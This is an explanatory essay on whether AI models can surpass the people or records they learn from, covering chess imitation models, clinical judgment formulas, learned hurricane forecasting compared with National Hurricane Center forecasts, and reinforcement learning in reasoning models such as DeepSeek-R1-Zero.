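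In the training data, a randomly chosen expert answers each question. A model that predicts these answers perfectly gives every answer its average probability across the experts:

*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

If the model then answers according to these probabilities, its score is the average of the experts' scores:

*R*(*f̄*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

For example, if three players find the best move 70%, 50% and 30% of the time, the model finds it 50% of the time. Under these conditions, a perfect imitator of a mixed group does worse than the group's best member, so the ceiling is lower than the ceiling argument implies.

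### How a low temperature turns imitation into a vote

Language models have a setting called the temperature, τ, which can change how likely they are to give each answer. Before picking an answer, the program usually raises each probability the model has learned to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1.

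The model's probabilities are averages over the experts, so its most likely answer is the one that would win a vote among them if each expert split their vote according to how often they give each answer. In an invented position with one good move and three blunders, three players each find the good move 40% of the time but tend to make different blunders.

| | Good move | Blunder A | Blunder B | Blunder C |
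|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player 2 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each player's favourite move is a blunder, so none of them would improve by always playing it. The good move becomes the most likely choice only when a model combines the three players' moves.

Now suppose all three players fall for the same trap and play blunder A 60% of the time. The good move still has a probability of 40%, but this time it loses the vote.

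| Temperature | Chance of the good move, different errors | Chance of the good move, same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the model choose the players' most common move, even when that move is a mistake. The players avoid the trap four times out of ten, but the model plays the blunder every time. More games from the same players would not help, because the blunder would still be the most common move.

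A real game contains both kinds of position. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature lets the model transcend its experts exactly when the answers that win the vote score higher than the best expert's, on average over all test questions. They also prove that this happens in two idealised cases. In one, a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random everywhere else.

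Both cases assume that errors are random, but we can't work out from the theory how random people's errors are. There is some evidence from chess. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a model that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, and found that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones. Its explanation is that players try to avoid mistakes, so their bad moves are more random than their good ones.

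### What happened when the model played

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people played on the free chess website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, one only on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

The games were strings of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models were not given a board or the rules. The text included each game's result, but training did not reward the models for winning.

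The researchers measured each ChessFormer's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three weakened settings of Stockfish. To rate these settings, they first had them play several hundred games against Maia, a family of programs that imitate human players at different levels. This put the settings at about 1552, 1842 and 2142 on Lichess's scale. A ChessFormer lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

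At a temperature of 0.001, where the choice of move is almost a pure vote, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures they lost this advantage. The model with the 1500 limit did not surpass the players it learned from at any temperature.

More precisely, the first model's rating is about 1450. A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% in a match, so the gap between this model and the best players it learned from is large. It is also much larger than the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings, which was 45 to 59 points.

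To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used full-strength Stockfish to analyse 100 games by the model with the 1000 limit. For each move the model played, they also sampled 100 moves it might have played at a temperature of 1.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.61% |
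| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.08% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.61% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a big mistake, and that different players make it in different positions. If so, a vote helps most in positions where a single player would have made a losing mistake.

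### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues think the games of stronger players were too similar for a vote to help. They measured how varied the moves were with the normalised entropy

−Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*) / log₂ *n*

where *p*(*a*) is the share of players who chose move *a* and *n* is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all the legal moves are equally popular. The average was highest in the games with the 1000 limit and lowest in those with the 1500 limit. In their interpretation, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The stronger player has learned things that the weaker one never does, even on a good day.

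This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The measure works only for positions that occur often enough to compare many players' choices, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game. The researchers also did not train a model on games with the same rating limit but more varied moves. Alternatively, a network this small may not be able to exceed a rating of about 1500 when it has to follow the game from text alone, no matter whose games it trains on.

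The success of the other two models is easier to trust because Maia shows the same pattern with a different kind of network, one that takes the board as input. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on players rated around 1100 had a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* had already explained this by comparing a game against Maia to one against a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out when they vote.

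ChessFormer beats the best single player in its data by giving the crowd's pooled answer, so it has no way to beat the crowd itself. Its rating of 1500 is far below master level. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### A formula that beat the psychologist it copied

Imitators can also improve on a single person. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged from personality questionnaire scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic.

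For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their ratings from a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores. The formula used no information about which ratings were right. He then checked both the psychologists and their formulas against the patients' actual diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula copied from one psychologist | 0.31 |
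| Formula copied from the pooled ratings | 0.33 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula copied from one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

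His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, which can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the psychologist's general approach but removes this variation, much as in Zhang and colleagues' case of a single expert who makes random errors. Copying the pooled ratings brought no gain, presumably because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the inconsistency.

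The improvements were small, and the typical formula was still less accurate than the pooled ratings. Goldberg also quotes an earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information means, a formula copied from them will repeat the error. The formula in the last row, which learned from the diagnoses instead of the psychologists' opinions, gives an idea of what imitation missed. It did better than all 29 psychologists and all the formulas copied from them.

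### Choosing the right specialist

People share many misconceptions, so a model that always follows the majority would often be wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways for a model to surpass its sources. Skill denoising removes scattered errors, skill selection gives the answer of whoever knows the subject, and skill generalization combines what different people know.

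They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, so that the models could not have learned the facts beforehand. For denoising, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts got over 80% of the facts right at a low temperature, but at a temperature of 1 it got only about as many right as a single expert. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to each question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

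Selection works differently. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's.

| | Medical questions | Legal questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Lawyer | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model, if both write equally about both fields | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model, if each writes 90% of the text in their own field | 84% | 84% | 84% |

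The last row needs no low temperature. The proof that an imitator is only average assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, and real writers choose their subjects. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

where *r* is an expert's expected reward on a question, *g* is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, whoever writes more about a question should tend to be the one who knows more about it.

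In one experiment, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some of 5,000 subject areas. The model got almost everything right when there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew. It did worse as the experts wrote more about areas they did not know.

Cunningham calls this mechanism specialization and points out that it depends on who chooses to write about a subject. A language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist because hydrologists write about water. For the same reason, it may answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. If the people who know least about a subject write the most about it, imitation can make a model worse than the average person.

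Selection also seems to help in chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a program that combines ten language models, each of which learned the style of a different master, and adjusts the mixture to the position. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish, it scored 15 points more than the model it started from, while the best of the ten scored 11.5 more. It outplayed its component models, but this result doesn't show that it plays anywhere near as well as the masters.

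### Combining what different people know

A model can sometimes answer a question that nobody in its data could. Suppose two customers know that a café's full breakfast costs $10. One also knows that it costs $7 without the eggs, and the other knows that it costs $8 without the juice. Neither knows the price without eggs or juice. A model that has learned from both customers, and treats each item as having its own price, can calculate that it is $5.

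Cunningham proves a result of this form in his model of questions with weighted attributes, and calls it interpolation. It meets his super-strong standard because the answer is better than anyone's. A possible real example is translating between two languages when no living person speaks both, although he had found no confirmed case.

This is harder than it looks for language models. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that needed two facts from different experts' areas, such as where a company's founder was born, when one expert knows only the founder and another only the birthplace. The model had been trained on 80,000 two-step examples, each within a single expert's area, and had learned nearly all the individual facts.

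| Method | Correct answers across areas |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple word statistics | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with the individual facts phrased in several ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate step before answering | Over 60% |

Writing down the founder's name splits a question that no expert could answer into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. The model still failed on many of these questions, so a model may not combine the knowledge it needs even when all of it is in the training data.

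Even a model that combined the facts perfectly would reach only conclusions that already followed from what people had written. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model gains an ability that none of its sources contain. The chess ideas AlphaZero found by playing against itself would be an example.

### Better assumptions and tacit knowledge

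Three of Cunningham's five mechanisms (noise, specialization and interpolation) roughly match the three in the taxonomy. The other two, better priors and tacit knowledge, may improve a model's performance further.

Priors are assumptions about which patterns are likely. Because their priors differ, a person and a computer can draw different conclusions from the same data, and the computer's conclusions may be better. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical AI that has read nothing written after 1601 and has to predict where Tycho Brahe will record Mars each evening. Brahe never discovered the laws of planetary motion, but training would favour anything in the network that helped it work them out.

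Such knowledge might not show up in ordinary conversation. Cunningham suggests that a model like this would give two different answers about Venus. If asked where Venus would be on 16 June, it would reply as an astronomer of the time would, errors included. But if it had to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it would do better to use the true pattern.

Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can evidently predict a path without finding the law behind it, and may then fail on an orbit unlike those it has seen.

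Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in their judgments but can't put into words. A designer might see at once which of two logos is more attractive, without being able to say why or to draw a better one. In Cunningham's model, the designer judges with one set of weights but can report only another, less accurate set. A computer that sees enough of these judgments can learn the accurate weights and then search for the design that scores highest.

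His main evidence for this mechanism is the summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones. The mechanism goes beyond pure imitation because the computer also searches through designs that no person has made. It also depends on how well the model has learned the designer's taste. A search through a million logos may find one that the model rates highly only because it learned that taste slightly wrong.

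### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a different case against the ceiling argument in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it.

A person can write "8,051 = 83 × 97" by multiplying the two factors, but a model that predicts the line from left to right has to factor 8,051. When the numbers have several hundred digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer predict such a line, though writing one is still easy. Similarly, a scientist can report the result of an experiment by reading an instrument, but a model that predicts the report has to predict how the experiment will turn out. Some texts also took days to write, yet the model has to predict each word in one pass through its network.

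To predict which mistake a particular person will make, a model may have to know both the right answer and how that person thinks. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who makes her character's mistakes on stage but need not be prone to them herself.

This is a good answer to the claim that training on human text must stop at human level. A model that predicts as well as a person can still lower its error, so training keeps pushing it to improve. Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept this, but they object that the difficulty of a task is little evidence of how well a given model will do it. Almost no text contains large numbers with their factors, so a model that never learns to factor them has almost no extra error. Training improves whatever reduces the error most easily with the network and data available, and the perfect predictor may be far out of reach. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes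 this too, calling it a separate question whether present architectures and data are enough.

Language models were already superhuman at predicting text by 2022. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) had people and models guess the next token, a word or a piece of one, in text from the web. Even GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, did consistently better than the people, but GPT-2 was not a superhuman writer. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes, a model can be better at this task and still be bad at planning, and its advantage may come from knowing more facts than a person does.

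Writing is also harder than predicting in one respect, because a writer has to continue from their own words. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay cite an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that this makes errors accumulate. If a chess model writes that a queen has left the board when it hasn't, the text no longer resembles anything in its training data, and the next sentence is more likely to be wrong too. With a 1% chance of such an error at each step and no way to recover, the chance that the text has gone wrong by step 100 is 63%. This figure depends heavily on the writer being unable to recover, and people often go back and correct their errors.

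Chess allows a direct test of the comparison with the actress. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts the move a player of a given rating would make in a given position. They collected over a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one.

They first checked whether Maia-2 still represented the important features of the position when it played badly. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the network's internal activity. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, with almost no difference between rating settings. They then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this activity into a move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. At settings below 1200, the retrained model chose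 the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%.

So at least one model that imitates weak players can play better than they do, as Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. But Maia-2 had also learned from players rated 2000 and above, so the experiment recovered an ability that some of those players had. Jiao and colleagues also relied on a chess engine to find positions where the strong setting was right. To draw out an ability that no person has, researchers would need a source of correct answers that does not depend on people.

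## Weather models: learning from records of nature

Weather archives record the temperature, pressure and wind that followed each state of the atmosphere, even on days when every forecast was wrong. A model trained to predict the next entry therefore learns from how the atmosphere behaved, rather than from how well people forecast it.

Older forecasting programs solve hand-written equations for how air, heat and moisture move, which takes hours on a supercomputer (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). Learned models contain no such equations and finish in minutes.

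### How a learned weather model works

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), by Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced the weather model GraphCast. The model covers the globe with about a million grid points, up to 28 kilometres apart, and represents the weather at each point with 227 numbers, such as the temperature and wind at 37 heights.

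1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago.
2. It predicts the state six hours from now.
3. The program feeds this prediction back in as if it were an observation. Twenty repetitions give a five-day forecast.
4. During training, the program compares the predictions with the archive and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, averaged over all points and variables.

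Each step starts from the network's own output, so errors can build up. The developers therefore also trained GraphCast on forecasts of up to 12 steps to teach it to continue from slightly wrong states.

Squared error has a drawback for storms. Suppose a hurricane will either hit a town, with winds of 100 km/h, or miss it, with winds of 20 km/h, and both are equally likely. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 60 km/h, which will not happen in either case. WeatherNext Cyclones, DeepMind's hurricane model, instead makes many forecasts of each storm, with different random numbers as an extra input. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), who presented this kind of network in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, train it to minimise

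average |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average |*X* − *X*′|

where *X* and *X*′ are two forecasts from the same starting point and *y* is what happened. In the example, a model that always forecasts 60 scores 40. A model that forecasts 100 half the time and 20 the other half scores 40 − 20 = 20, which is better. Training therefore favours forecasts that look like real outcomes and occur about as often.

### The physics inside the record

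Most learned weather models train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics model to fill the gaps between measurements. The best known, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, covers every hour since 1940.

In the simplest case, with one number and one instrument, a reanalysis computes

record = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

*K* = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²)

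where σ_f and σ_m are the typical errors of the physics model's short forecast and of the measurement. Suppose the physics model forecasts 20 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer shows 23 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. *K* is 4/5, and the record becomes 22.4 °C. Without a thermometer nearby, the record would simply be the physics model's 20 °C. ERA5 does a far more elaborate version of this for the whole atmosphere, in windows of 12 hours.

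Explicit knowledge enters a learned model through its data. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models learned.

But a network trained on the archive can forecast better than the physics model. GraphCast learned from ERA5 and then beat the European centre's own leading physics model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. A physics model forecasting five days ahead has no measurements from those five days, but the archive's entry for the fifth day includes them. The network trains on such entries, so it can learn to avoid errors that the physics model makes every time.

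It also inherits errors that the measurements did not correct. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the small, violent core of a hurricane, and its storms are often weaker than the real ones. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms will be. The European centre's own AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple formula based on past storms, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In tests on storms from 2025, a correction cut the model's error to a third of its original size.

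DeepMind's developers added a second record for their hurricane model. The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and from IBTrACS, a database of almost 5,000 storms that experts have compiled, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Human judgment goes into these entries too. *Forecast Verification Report*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), describes a storm's final track as a "subjectively smoothed" history. But as with the astronomer's logbook, a model learns more from the database about storms than about the people who described them. Those people also described each storm after it ended, when they knew where it had gone.

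### DeepMind's model against the hurricane forecasters

DeepMind published results from its storm-forecasting model in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of position, wind strength and size were about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The developers cannot fully explain how the model predicts a storm's strength with grid points 28 kilometres apart, since forecasters had assumed this required a very fine grid.

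Those comparisons were with other models. A comparison with people is also possible, because every year the NHC checks its official forecasts against what happened. The table uses the errors that Cangialosi and colleagues report for 2025, converted to kilometres.

| Region and lead time | Position error, NHC (km) | Position error, DeepMind (km) | Wind error, NHC (km/h) | Wind error, DeepMind (km/h) |
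|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 58 | 49 | 17 | 17 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 151 | 123 | 27 | 27 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 312 | 321 | 38 | 41 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 51 | 51 | 15 | 16 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 97 | 84 | 19 | 24 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 207 | 162 | 26 | 31 |

The model was usually better at predicting where a storm would go, but the forecasters were as good or better at predicting how strong it would be. The samples are small, with 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way.

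The forecasters also had help from AI. The NHC began using AI models during the 2025 season, so for most of these storms its staff could see DeepMind's forecast before issuing their own. By October 2026 they relied on it heavily. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that they closely matched their predictions for Hurricane Isaias to the model's. Forecasters without AI would probably have done worse than the official forecasts. Where the official forecast was less accurate than DeepMind's, the forecasters would have done better on average by copying DeepMind's.

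The model's lead in predicting tracks continued in 2026. Local 10 cites figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. The model's track forecasts were better than the official ones, by as much as 30% at five days, and its wind strength forecasts were about as good. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead on tracks in mid-October. These figures are preliminary and come mostly from the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) notes that only one Atlantic storm became a hurricane that year.

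Lowry writes that three days before Isaias reached Florida, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main physics-based models put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

The US National Weather Service still tells the public that the official forecast is better than any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's own figures show that this was false for storm tracks in 2025 at most lead times.

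### What forecasters still add

Forecasters are still better at judging the strength of some storms. For Hurricane Isaias, the official forecasts of wind strength were 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). Brown points out that a specialist, unlike the model, studies live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure.

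Specialists also decide which models to trust for a given storm and blend their forecasts. Part of this work is already automated. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the best forecasts of wind strength came from HCCA, an NHC formula that weights several models by past performance and corrects their usual biases.

The official forecast is also steadier. Models are rerun every six hours, and the predicted landfall can move back and forth between runs, which is a serious problem for an official who has to order an evacuation. NHC forecasters prefer gradual changes, even at some loss of accuracy, so a comparison of average errors understates the value of their forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts shifted far more between updates than the official ones. However, the NHC's director, Michael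 Brennan, gave the steadiness of the AI models as a reason for relying on them during Isaias.

Overruling the model is hard because nobody can see why it produces a given forecast. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Michael Lowry calls such models a "black box" and says meteorologists don't know why a forecast is right or wrong.

### Storms that the record lacks

A learned model has the most trouble with events that are rare or absent in its archive. Nakamura (2026) recounts in *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* how researchers at the University at Albany checked DeepMind's hurricane model against storms worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. The model's average error in wind strength was smaller than that of the US government's physics-based hurricane model. But it tended to forecast weaker storms than occurred, especially several days ahead, and it underestimated rapid strengthening.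 It was also overconfident, because the actual wind speed fell outside its predicted range more often than it should have. The researchers tested an older version, so the current one may do better.

Yet the model's best-known success was in forecasting a rare, extreme storm. In October 2025, about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, the model gave forecasters confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. For the first time, the NHC predicted that a storm still in Category 1 would reach Category 5, the top of the scale.

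Melissa was unusual, but the archive contains other Category 5 storms. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a weather network on ERA5 after removing every storm of Category 3 or above. It forecast ordinary weather as well as a network trained on the full data, but it could not forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the network could still forecast them there with some skill, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

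This is a different kind of limit, set by the range of events in the record. It affects physics models less because their equations also apply to storms stronger than any on record. The limit may matter more as the climate warms and conditions move away from those in the record.

### What text records about the world

People write down what happened, including prices, election results and the outcomes of experiments. A model that predicts such text well must, to some extent, predict the events. This partly answers Sutton's objection that language models predict what people say rather than what happens.

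In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues compared language models with 171 human experts on BrainBench, a test built from summaries of 2023 neuroscience studies. Each question pairs a real summary with a copy that has the same background and methods but a changed result, for example a decrease in brain activity instead of an increase. The experts chose the version they thought was real. The researchers calculated the probability each language model assigned to the words of each version, and counted the more probable version as the model's answer.

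The experts averaged 63% and the models 81%, where guessing would give 50%. Even people who rated their expertise on a question in the top fifth were right only 66% of the time. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the studies. The models also did much worse without the background and methods, so they were not just relying on the wording of the result.

The models beat the average expert, the weakest of Cunningham's four standards. Both versions also came from published studies, and a model may have learned which kinds of results get published. Failed experiments often leave no text, whereas a weather archive has an entry for every hour, eventful or not.

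The experts scored lower than the models, but their answers were still useful. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) combined the experts' answers with the models', giving more weight to confident answers. The combination did better than the models alone because people and models found different questions hard.

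*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to AI research. Given descriptions of two methods, a model had to predict which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of the time, did no better than chance. The researchers then trained another model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 pairs of methods with known results and let it search for related papers. The trained model got 77% right on 1,585 new pairs. In language processing, it scored 64%, while 25 human experts scored 49%. It also scored about 64% on unpublished ideas, so it had learned more than what tends to get published. The gap between o3 and the trained model suggests that reading the literature was not enough for this task, and that direct training on outcomes made the difference.

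Even a model that predicts outcomes accurately can be a poor guide to what to do. A forecast does not change where a hurricane goes, but most records of human affairs include the effects of what people did. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the prediction would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. To learn what happens to such patients without intensive care, a model would need records of some who did not receive it, or data from a trial.

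## Reasoning models: does trial and error add ability or only reliability?

A language model can learn by trial and error in any subject where a computer can check the result. In mathematics, for example, the model attempts a problem, a program compares its final number with an answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which have had a lot of this training, write out long working before they answer, and they solve far more problems on the first attempt than their base models do. Researchers disagree about whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using abilities that the base model had learned from human text but rarely showed.

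### Learning from a group of answers

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward *r*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final result with the key, and in programming it runs tests on the code.
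3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer: *A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of *A*.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58.

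| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | |

A rare success has a large effect on the model. But if all the answers are wrong, none of their scores differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

The verifier checks only the final result. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every step of the reasoning therefore gets the same advantage, so training also rewards faulty steps in answers that happen to come out right.

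### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it trained with this method from a base model with 671 billion parameters (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Developers usually have a base model imitate written solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because, in line with the ceiling argument, it expected imitation to leave the model "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

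In each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when it answered each question repeatedly and gave its most common answer. The average human contestant scores far lower. In programming contests, R1-Zero did better than about 80% of human participants.

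The model's answers also grew longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its own steps and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this.

R1-Zero needed more from people than AlphaGo Zero did. People supplied the questions and the answer keys, and the base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek says this pretraining enabled the model to write plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the pretraining text also contained answers from OpenAI's models.

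DeepSeek also built a version that first imitated a few thousand readable solutions. It scored 59% on the AIME after imitation alone, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 74%. The finished model, R1, reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, but on a Chinese mathematics olympiad R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. R1 had also trained on general tasks such as writing, so we can't tell whether the imitation stage lowered its olympiad score. But R1-Zero didn't need that stage to become good at mathematics.

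### The base model catches up

R1-Zero's scores count single attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them hundreds of attempts at each problem, and found a different pattern. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

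The trained models scored higher on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base models caught up as the number of attempts grew, and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The table shows one training run of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on olympiad-style problems.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
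|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. In 256 independent attempts at either problem, its probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while the average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

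Something like this seems to have happened on the AIME. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not add new ways of reasoning. They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. These solutions were about as probable as the base model's own most typical ones, but the test covered only two problems.

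The evidence that base models catch up with trained models is stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Yue and colleagues also tested six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. At 256 attempts, all six trained models did slightly better than the base model, solving 96.4% to 97.4% of the problems against its 96.2%. In the training run above, most of the decline at 256 attempts came after step 150. By then pass@1 was hardly rising on new problems but was still rising quickly on the training problems, which looks like the model was fitting too closely to the 2,000 problems it practised on.

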